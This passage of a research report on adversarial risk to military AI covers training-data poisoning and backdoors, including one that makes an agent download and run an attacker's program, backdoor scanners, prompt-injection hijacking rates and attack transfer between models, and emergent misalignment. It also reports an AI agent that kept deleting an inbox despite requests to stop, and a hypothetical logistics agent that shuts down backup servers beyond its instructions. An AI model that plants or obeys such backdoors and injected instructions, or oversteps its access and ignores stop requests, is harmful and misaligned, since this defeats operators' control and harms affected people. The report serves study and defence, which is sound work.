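The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when each word is hard to predict from the words before it. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

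The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data. If poisoning required 0.1% of the training data, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the same length for that model and about 7,000 for the smallest. If it instead requires a fixed number of documents, a bigger model is no harder to poison. It may even be easier, because a bigger training set draws on more places where an attacker could leave documents.

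The linear example suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, however many clean ones come in between. Training on clean text after the poisoning did slowly weaken a different backdoor they planted, which made a model switch from English to German.

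The study's backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice and does little harm, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's largest models. The study also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. Anthropic adds in its summary that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting documents into the training data. Accounts written for defence readers have left out these limits. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, attackers "need only to post 250 poisoned documents online" to plant a backdoor in a model of any size. But the researchers put their documents directly into the training data, and Graf and colleagues estimate that if an attacker posted 250 comments on suitable pages, only about ten would end up in the training data.

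### Harmful backdoors and later training

In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a backdoor by training them to behave helpfully until they saw a cue such as a particular year. Several kinds of safety training then failed to remove it. The team planted the backdoor directly, after pretraining, so the experiment did not show that an outsider could do the same through web text.

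Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful behaviour by further training a finished model of eight billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. However, an attacker would have to get poisoned examples into the data for this later training, which developers usually select privately.

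In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues joined the two steps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which tested whether poisoned web text alone could make a finished agent run an attacker's program. They trained models of up to four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The more successful trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear on a computer at Anthropic without the attacker's help.

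When a request contained such a path, the largest agent issued a command to download and run the attacker's program in 92.7% of test cases. Without a trigger, the agents almost never did so. Poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general ability tests and a clean one scored 58.3%, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning.

The 92.7% figure needs some care, because a test case counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, then

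1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

gives a p of only about 8%. The average for a single attempt may be higher, because some requests may set off the command more reliably than others. But even 8% would be enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up every day.

This backdoor took far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one, about 500,000 at a share of 0.1%. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with a second trigger, a string of rare punctuation marks that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. In those runs, the rate of success within 32 attempts fell from 20.0% with 500,000 documents to 1.4% with 2,500. So 250 documents seem too few to implant a dangerous action that survives post-training, at least in models this small.

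Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test anything larger.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for opinions. They poisoned models with comments that praised one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the praised company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Post-training removed most of the effect, bringing the figures to 54.0% and 51.3%, though smaller models kept more of it. The trends may differ because post-training affects how a model answers any question about two products but contains nothing about the attacker's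 file paths. False facts may last longer than preferences. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes an experiment in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to spread harmful errors.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Defenders have become better at finding backdoors without knowing the trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that relies on three patterns. First, a poisoned model tends to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned it, sometimes including the trigger, when a tester feeds it the markers that normally structure a chat. Second, a trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable. Third, part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, and in some models a single token is enough. In such a model, the tester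 who faced 2.5 billion pairs of words would have to try only 50,000 single words.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who only rents access to a model can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that made a coding agent insert a different flaw into every program would be harder to find.

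Other methods give an analyst partial information. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a technique that looks for phrases close in meaning to a backdoor's trigger. On a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the top-ranked group contained phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but an analyst could use them to narrow the search for the trigger.

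*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German. Patterns inside the models separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Suppressing those patterns did not always stop the behaviour, so a defender who finds a backdoor may still be unable to disable it. These tests used backdoors that researchers planted, mostly with fixed and conspicuous triggers. A real opponent would try to evade the published scanners.

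### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison commercial language models is by the pro-Russian Pravda network. The network has about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, and it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people read them. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, argued in early 2025 that the sites were probably meant for machines because they were so awkward for human readers. It named the practice "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model), though its members wrote only of "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

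In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy took this to mean that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data. But NewsGuard's statement, quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages a chatbot finds by searching the web when someone asks a question.

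Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots. According to a University of Technology Sydney summary (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers attribute these answers to data voids, which are topics on which reliable outlets have published so little that a search returns mostly propaganda. This test and NewsGuard's were both small, and NewsGuard's choice of questions made a high rate of repeated disinformation more likely.

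Later work also points to searching. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave about the 2026 Latvian election. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state were cited in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the election, although a stepped-up campaign to influence voters might have raised it. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. That figure shows how bad the problem can get in a data void, but it is weak evidence about ordinary questions.

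A shortage of other sources does not rule out a deliberate operation, because an adversary can look for such gaps and fill them. There is some evidence of plans to do this. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The documents describe reference websites built for AI developers to collect, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. These are the agency's plans, whereas Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* names a web developer from Crimea as the founder and operator of the Pravda network.

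There is therefore fairly strong evidence of deliberate attempts, but only weak evidence that Pravda's articles changed what models learned in training. A chatbot can find and cite a page without having trained on it. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would better test what the models learned. Whether a model learned a claim or found it through search affects the repair, because a company can drop a site from its search results in a day, but a learned claim may stay until the company retrains the model.

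### The attacker's problems compared

Corrupting a system in advance takes longer than deceiving one in use. A painted truck or a planted email can work the same day. With poisoned web text, a developer has to collect the text, the text has to pass the filters, and its effect has to survive post-training. This is too slow for an opponent who wants to act next week, and the opponent may not learn whether it worked until the model is released. But a backdoor already in place remains available until the owner retrains or replaces the model, and it can be designed to activate on a set date without further action.

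An adversary's access also varies more. Anyone can publish on the web, so an adversary can try to poison the commercial models in a portal like GenAI.mil, which learn from web text. An army's own drone footage is not public, so poisoning it would take an insider or a break-in. The Amazon Q intruder needed neither patience nor access to training data, because one badly configured permission let them tamper with an official update.

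Poisoned web text is hard to direct at one target because it reaches any model trained on it, possibly including the opponent's own. A well-chosen trigger, such as the file path that would seldom come up outside one company, narrows the effect, but the opponent has to guess months ahead what the target system will see. If the trigger is rare, the opponent must also get it in front of the system, as with instruction injection. In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, the rare trigger succeeded in only 10.5% of cases, even with 32 attempts at each.

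Poisoning also leaves evidence that the attacker doesn't control. Developers can search their stored training data once they know what to look for, and Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects them. Large campaigns also attract attention, as the Pravda network did. RAND expected quick repairs after most evasion attacks, but repairing a backdoor can be slower, even after it is found. Graf and colleagues warn that poisoned pretraining data may force a developer to retrain the model from scratch. Until the new model is ready, the owner must either go without the system or rely on one with a known backdoor.

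## How the risk changes when a failure can be triggered

Most failure rates come from tests in which nobody is trying to break the system. The argument that such rates are too optimistic has three premises:

1. Deployed AI systems have inputs on which they fail badly.
2. Opponents can find some of those inputs.
3. Opponents can present them at a time of their choosing.

If all three hold, failure rates from tests without an adversary understate the risk. The size of the gap depends on the system and on whether anyone decides to attack it.

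### Intentional and unintentional failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, 2019) lists intentional and unintentional failures together for developers, lawyers and policymakers. It defines an intentional failure as one caused by an active adversary trying to subvert the system, and an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe result. The six unintentional failures include reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want, and distributional shift, in which conditions differ from those in testing. The eleven intentional failures include altered inputs, poisoning and backdoors. They also include model theft, although a stolen model may still work perfectly for its owner.

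Seven of the eleven attacks involve no unauthorised access. Someone who alters a picture to fool a classifier submits it as any other user would, so stricter logins would not stop the attack.

The same flaw can cause both intentional and unintentional failures. Kumar and colleagues classify errors on altered inputs as intentional failures, and errors on "natural adversarial examples", unaltered inputs that a system happens to get wrong, as unintentional ones. An image-recognition program may misidentify a truck in low sun and a truck with a painted pattern because of the same weakness.

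Later guidance kept the division between intentional and unintentional failures. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists unintentional failures separately from attacks and adds badly specified objectives. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) treats the eleven intentional failures as candidates for the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. But the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, defines "AI corruption" to include both deliberate attacks and accidents such as heavy fog in front of a sensor. A shared term suits engineers who have to keep a system running whatever the cause. An estimate of risk has to separate the causes, because an adversary can time an attack for the day of an offensive, while fog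 is no more likely on that day than on any other.

### Two formulas

Chance risk is the average harm over the inputs that normally occur. Write p(x) for the probability that input x comes up in ordinary use, and h(x) for the harm that follows, which is zero if the system handles x correctly. Then

chance risk = Σ p(x) × h(x)

where Σ means adding up the products for all inputs. Adversarial risk is the harm of the worst input the attacker can reach, multiplied by the probability that someone able to attack chooses to. If A is the set of inputs within the attacker's reach and q is that probability,

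adversarial risk = q × max h(x), for x in A

The formula for adversarial risk leaves out the frequencies p(x), because an input that might not come up in a century of ordinary use is still a risk if an attacker can supply it. To reach an input, an attacker has to find it and deliver it to the system, so A is smaller for a closed military network than for a public chatbot.

Computer scientists usually leave out q. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial risk as the average error when an attacker replaces each ordinary input with the worst one within a small distance of it. This definition treats an attack as certain and describes only the system. No test of the system can measure q, because q depends on the opponent's aims and fears.

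*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) defines ordinary risk as the special case of adversarial risk in which the adversary can change nothing. An attacker who can choose to leave an input alone can let every ordinary failure happen, and may be able to cause others by changing inputs. The failure rate under attack is therefore at least as high as the ordinary failure rate.

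### Do all systems have inputs on which they fail badly?

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) considers an idealised case in which every input is a string of n zeros and ones, and all strings are equally likely. It proves that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of the strings, an attacker can make it wrong every time by changing about 1.53√n digits on average. For a string of a million digits, that is about 1,530 changes, or 0.15% of the digits. The theorem does not apply directly to photographs or emails, which are not random strings, and it does not give the attacker a practical way to find the right changes.

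Tests of real systems mostly support the premise. All 13 models in the hijacking competition failed at least once, as did the Go programs despite their skill. The best evidence against it comes from Anthropic's test of a browser agent running on its Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. But the company was testing its own product, and zero successes in 129 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time.

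The setting can affect the risk as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A narrow system with few kinds of input may therefore have no inputs that an opponent can use to make it fail. General-purpose agents that read outside material probably do have such inputs.

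### Can opponents find them?

If a system errs on one input in a million, a tester who draws inputs at random needs about three million for a 95% chance of seeing an error. An attacker can instead search for the inputs that cause errors. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a search that uses the failures of weaker versions of an agent to find similar situations where the finished agent fails. In simulated driving and humanoid control, it found catastrophic failures in minutes to hours, while standard testing took days or could miss them.

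A weak search for failures can make a system look safer than it is. Uesato and colleagues tested five published defences for image classifiers. One had reported 75% accuracy under attack on a standard collection of photographs, and a stronger attack reduced this to zero. Only a defence that trained the model on attacked images kept roughly its reported accuracy of 47%. The other four had made bad inputs harder for one search method to find but had not removed them.

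CAISI found the same problem in a language-model agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model on some tasks in a simulated workplace and tested them on others. The best attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments they were not designed for.

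Newer models resist prompt injection better, but unevenly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, quotes results in which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 43.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. An opponent's chances therefore depend heavily on which model the target uses.

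These attacks also depend on access. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021), a paper for a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how researchers reverse-engineered a commercial antivirus product from public information. They found strings of characters that the program associated with harmless files and added them to 384 malicious files, and the program passed 84% of them. A state may find its rival's systems less exposed, and Hoffman warns attackers that repeated probing may tip off the defender. The National Academies committee concluded that attacks requiring free access to a model are unlikely to be practical against air force systems with normal protections, but added that attacks developed on more accessible models may also work on protected ones.

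### Choosing the moment

An invented example shows what timing changes. A system errs on one input in a million and handles 1,000 a day. It makes 0.001 errors a day on average, so it fails about once in 2.7 years, and the probability of a failure on any given day is about 0.1%. An attacker has five independent tries on a chosen day, each with a 50% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is

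1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97, or 97%

The total number of failures may hardly change. About 0.37 failures a year happen by chance. If there is a 10% chance of an attack each year, attacks add about 0.1, which an engineer looking at annual averages might consider tolerable.

Now suppose a failure does one unit of harm on an ordinary day but 1,000 units on the one day a year when an offensive begins. Accidental failures then cause an expected 1.4 units or so of harm a year, of which 1.0 comes from the day of the offensive. An attacker will choose that day, so a 10% annual chance of an attack adds about 97 units. Even a 0.15% annual chance of an attack adds more expected harm than accidental failures do.

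The 97% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and measurements suggest that they usually are not. The rates in the table come from CAISI's test, the Schneier post, VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column shows what the rates would have been if the attempts had been independent.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
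|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

Repetition helps the attacker in every row, but less than it would if the tries were independent. A likely reason is that the averages mix easy cases with hard ones, and repeating an attack that never works achieves nothing. In the extreme case, the 50% in the invented example could mean that an attack always works on half of all systems and never on the rest. Five tries would then succeed only 50% of the time. This would cut the added risk in the offensive example to 50 units, still far above chance risk. An attacker with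 a copy of the target could also find out in advance which half the target belongs to.

An attacker can trigger a failure only when the system is taking in input that the attacker can influence. A truck painted to fool drones has no effect while the drones are grounded, and a planted email has no effect until an AI agent opens it. An update may also remove the weakness before the attacker can use it. Attackers can therefore choose the timing only within limits, and they have the most freedom against systems that constantly take in outside material.

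### What happens to redundancy

Engineers often guard against failure by using several systems for the same job. Suppose three independent systems each fail 1% of the time. All three fail together with probability 0.01³, or once in a million. Now suppose that an attack fools the first with probability 0.9, and each further one with probability 0.6 given that it has fooled those before. The probability that it fools all three is

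0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324, or about 32%

A majority vote does worse, because the attacker needs to fool only two systems. The vote fails by chance about 0.03% of the time, but under attack it fails at least 54% of the time.

The figure of one in a million is optimistic even for chance failures, because they are seldom fully independent. Fog, for example, can blind three cameras at once. But an attacker can search specifically for inputs that fool all the systems.

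*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often attacks carry over from one model to another. The study tested agents running on six models in 630 cases, each of which paired an everyday web task with a planted text. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. GPT-5 fell for 13% of the attacks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for 20% and DeepSeek-R1 for 43%. If their failures were independent, all three would fall for the same attack in about 1.1% of cases, or about seven of the 630.

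The real overlap was much larger. Of the 80 attacks that fooled GPT-5, 90.0% also fooled Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 88.8% also fooled DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues report these rates only for pairs of models, but the rates imply a minimum for all three. Eight of the 80 attacks failed against Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nine against DeepSeek-R1, so at least 63 fooled all three models. That is nine times as many as would be expected if the models failed independently.

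How often attacks transferred depended on which model they had worked on. Attacks that worked on GPT-5, the hardest of the six to fool, succeeded against the other five 82.5% of the time on average, while attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 carried over only 39.1% of the time. The hijacking competition showed the same pattern, though Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. In an earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), most attacks suited one model and task, but a significant minority worked widely with small changes.

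The 0.6 in the example is therefore plausible for an attacker who starts with the most robust of the three systems, but too high for an attacker who starts with the weakest. The three systems can't all fail together more often than the most robust one fails, so adding one very resistant system helps more than adding several ordinary ones. Giving the systems different inputs, such as radar and camera data, also helps. Three language models that read the same email will all receive the instruction planted in it.

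### Why an opponent may hold back

All these success rates assume that someone attacks. A government that expects retaliation may decide not to, which lowers q, the probability of an attack. But q is unlikely to stay constant, since retaliation is a weaker deterrent for a government that has already decided to fight. It would then be highest when a failure would do the most harm, and an average over peaceful years would understate it.

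An opponent who knows of a rare weakness in a system also has reason to save it for war, because using it reveals it, and the defender can then retrain the system or block the input. The maker of the antivirus product, for example, said that it fixed the flaw soon after the researchers reported it. But waiting is risky, because the defender may remove the weakness by accident. If each update had a hypothetical 30% chance of removing it, the weakness would survive three updates only about 34% of the time.

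The attacker may lose little from a repair if a close variant of the attack still works. Hoffman points out that developers can't simply patch a learned model as they would ordinary software, and that retraining against one deception may leave the model open to another, as happened with the Go programs. A weakness held in reserve is most valuable if the defender would need weeks to repair it, because the war may be over by then.

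Attackers also risk discovery if they need many tries. Hoffman cites a security executive's calculation that a malware detector that catches 99% of attempts has a more than 99% chance of missing at least one in 500. This is correct if the attempts are independent, but the detector would catch an average of 99 attempts before missing one. Those detections would matter to a state planning a surprise attack, though an anonymous criminal may not mind them.

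Finally, an opponent may have easier options than attacking the AI system. Hoffman expects attackers to avoid machine-learning defences if they can, for instance by tricking an employee into revealing a password. The National Academies committee says that ordinary software flaws, insiders and network attacks often outweigh the newer threats to AI. RAND reached a similar view of painted patterns after field tests. If an opponent could do the same harm just as easily by jamming a radio link, a flaw in the AI system adds little to the total risk, so repairing it would do little to reduce that risk.

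### When triggering matters

An adversary's ability to trigger failures raises total risk most for a system that rarely fails by chance but would do serious harm if it failed at the wrong moment. A good record then gives little reassurance, because it covers only the inputs the system has received so far. The danger is greater if opponents can practise on the same model or a similar one, if the system reads material they can write, and if its backups receive the same material. An agent that is built on a public language model and summarises foreign documents for a military headquarters meets all these conditions.

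Triggering matters much less if failures are already common. A program that errs on 5% of 1,000 daily inputs makes 50 mistakes a day, so its users have to check its work anyway. One more error caused by an attacker makes little difference unless it hides something important, such as a particular vehicle. The added risk is also small if operators can easily reverse the result, or if nobody with the skill to attack would gain from it. An army could reasonably put off fixing a flaw in its leave-booking software and spend the money on its targeting system, even if the booking software fails more often.

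## When an induced failure is a loss of control

Most of the attacks described so far can do harm, but the victim can still switch the system off. Whether an induced failure is also a loss of control depends on who can direct or stop the system afterwards.

### Three outcomes

| Outcome | Who can direct or stop the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation | Its operator | An image-recognition program overlooks a painted convoy |
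| Takeover | The attacker | An agent obeys a planted instruction and sends its user's files to an outsider |
| Loss of control | Nobody | An agent has spread to computers its operator can't reach, and responds to no one's commands |

Directing a system and stopping it are separate powers that different people may hold. In most takeovers, the attacker directs the agent but the operator can still shut it down. The takeover then lasts only until the operator notices, so attackers try to hide it. Most scenarios in Gray Swan's hijacking competition required them to do so.

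Reliable control means being able to stop a system before it does serious harm. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), an essay for the US defence think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent rapidly deleted her inbox and kept going despite her requests to stop. If such an agent deleted 50 messages a minute and its owner needed ten minutes to end the program, she would lose 500 messages, which she might be able to restore from a backup. But an armed system could finish an entire attack in less than ten minutes.

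*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) draws the line elsewhere, defining loss of control by whether a system's operators can predict, constrain or override what it pursues. On that definition, many takeovers are losses of control too. Distinguishing takeovers from losses of control is still useful in practice, because an attacker who is in control can call the operation off. The victim can threaten that attacker or bargain for a halt, but neither would help against a system that nobody directs.

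### A jammed drone

Suppose an army sends out an armed drone programmed to continue its mission if the radio link fails, and an opponent jams the link. The operator can no longer recall the drone, and the opponent can't steer it either, because jamming only blocks signals.

Nobody can stop an artillery shell in flight, but few people would call it out of control, because the gunner constrained it by aiming. The drone can't be stopped either, but its operator may have set limits in advance, such as a patrol area and a list of permitted targets. The battery also limits the drone, which can travel at most 40 kilometres if it has 40 minutes of charge left and flies at 60 kilometres an hour. As long as these limits suit the situation, the jamming has only degraded the system.

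Now suppose a ceasefire begins ten minutes after the jamming starts. For the remaining 30 minutes, the drone may attack targets that its operator wants to spare, and nobody can stop it. This is a loss of control, though a short one within a limited area. It can happen without misalignment, since the software may be following its instructions exactly. The army could instead program the drone to fly home when it loses the link, but then anyone with a jammer could end the mission.

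### A poisoned model that still obeys

If an opponent poisons a targeting model so that it overlooks vehicles with a yellow mark, the result is degradation rather than loss of control, because the operators can still start the model, stop it and change its settings. The opponent chose the error and can decide which vehicles to mark, but can't give the model a new order.

A different backdoor could amount to a takeover. If it makes an agent run an attacker's program, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, that program could give the attacker continuing access to the computer.

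Dependence on a model can also weaken the operators' control. If they suspect during a battle that the model has been poisoned, but have no other way to find targets, switching it off would leave them unable to find any. They can still switch it off, so they have control in the sense used here, but they may not do so.

### An agent that goes further than its attacker wanted

Suppose an opponent plants text that tells an army's AI logistics agent to delete one unit's maintenance records. The agent deletes them, then finds that a backup keeps restoring them. It uses its access to shut down the backup servers, which also hold medical records that the opponent did not want to affect.

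The incident begins as a takeover, but the attacker may have no way to stop the agent afterward. Someone who plants an instruction in an email can't count on the agent reading a second one. Once the agent goes beyond its instructions, the operator may be the only one who can stop it. If the operator can't, the takeover has become a loss of control.

Conventional malware has already spread further than intended. Scharre writes that Stuxnet, a program aimed at Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, although built-in safeguards prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, spread beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide. Both cases show that attackers may release something they can't contain. But an AI agent can devise new steps towards a goal, which neither program could do, so the cases don't show how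 an agent would behave.

### Small tampering with broad effects

An adversary who poisons a model may also cause failures beyond the planned one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on one narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

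The model's rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

Two control experiments suggest that insecure code does not cause the effect by itself. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that one control answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither control model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The original researchers suspected that the model had learned something about the intentions behind the answers, which look malicious when insecure code is slipped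 in unannounced but helpful when the user has asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect well beyond programming. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when someone asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which would help an attacker because reviewers are less likely to notice them.

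The researchers also found a likely mechanism. They compared the model's internal activity before and after the training and found a pattern that had grown stronger. In ordinary text, this pattern usually responds to toxic speech from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the altered models reduced them. A model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining. Training it on harmful answers may strengthen its tendency to imitate the kind of speaker who would give them, including that speaker's other habits.

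In these tests, an attacker needed far more bad data than the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor. With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 1,500 (25%) of the health advice examples or 4,500 (75%) of the code examples were bad. The bad examples also had to be in the data for later training, not in web text. The effect was easy to reverse, since about 120 examples of secure code brought the rate of misaligned answers down to 0.1%.

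A person who posts comments on websites is therefore unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues name a more practical route, which is to use the services that let customers train a developer's model on their own data. An attacker could also train an open-weight model on data entirely of their choosing and offer it for download.

### How widely the effect occurs

Later studies confirm that emergent misalignment occurs, but disagree about how common it is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code twice each, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in four large models after insecure-code training, including the newer GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

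Smaller models are not immune to other kinds of bad data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters on 13 different datasets. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous content, on subjects outside the training data. If a model misbehaved at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its score was

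(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.5, because misbehaviour has increased by half the possible amount. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and were not clearly related to model size. On the original eight questions, insecure code produced no misaligned answers in these models, to two decimal places, which agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding for models below 200 billion parameters. Other datasets had much larger effects.

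The two newest models were the least affected, but this may not mean that developers have solved the problem. The training method changed only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which could explain its near-zero score. At the other extreme, Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on general ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may just be mistakes. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset and used other language models to judge the answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misaligned answers about 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and subject, while training on correct answers rarely produced any.

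Stopping training early can prevent much of the damage. In five of the seven runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment in open models, a developer could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the coding skill the model was learning. This helps a developer who causes misalignment by accident, but an attacker who wants a misaligned model would keep training.

### Misconduct that waits for a cue

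Emergent misalignment can also stay hidden until a prompt contains a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when the mixture was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. They then asked the same questions but told the models to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the programming data. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5% insecure code. The thresholds of 25% and 75% in the OpenAI study therefore may not apply to tests that contain the right trigger.

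Further training on good examples worked better than mixing them in. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the cue, still about ten times the rate without it.

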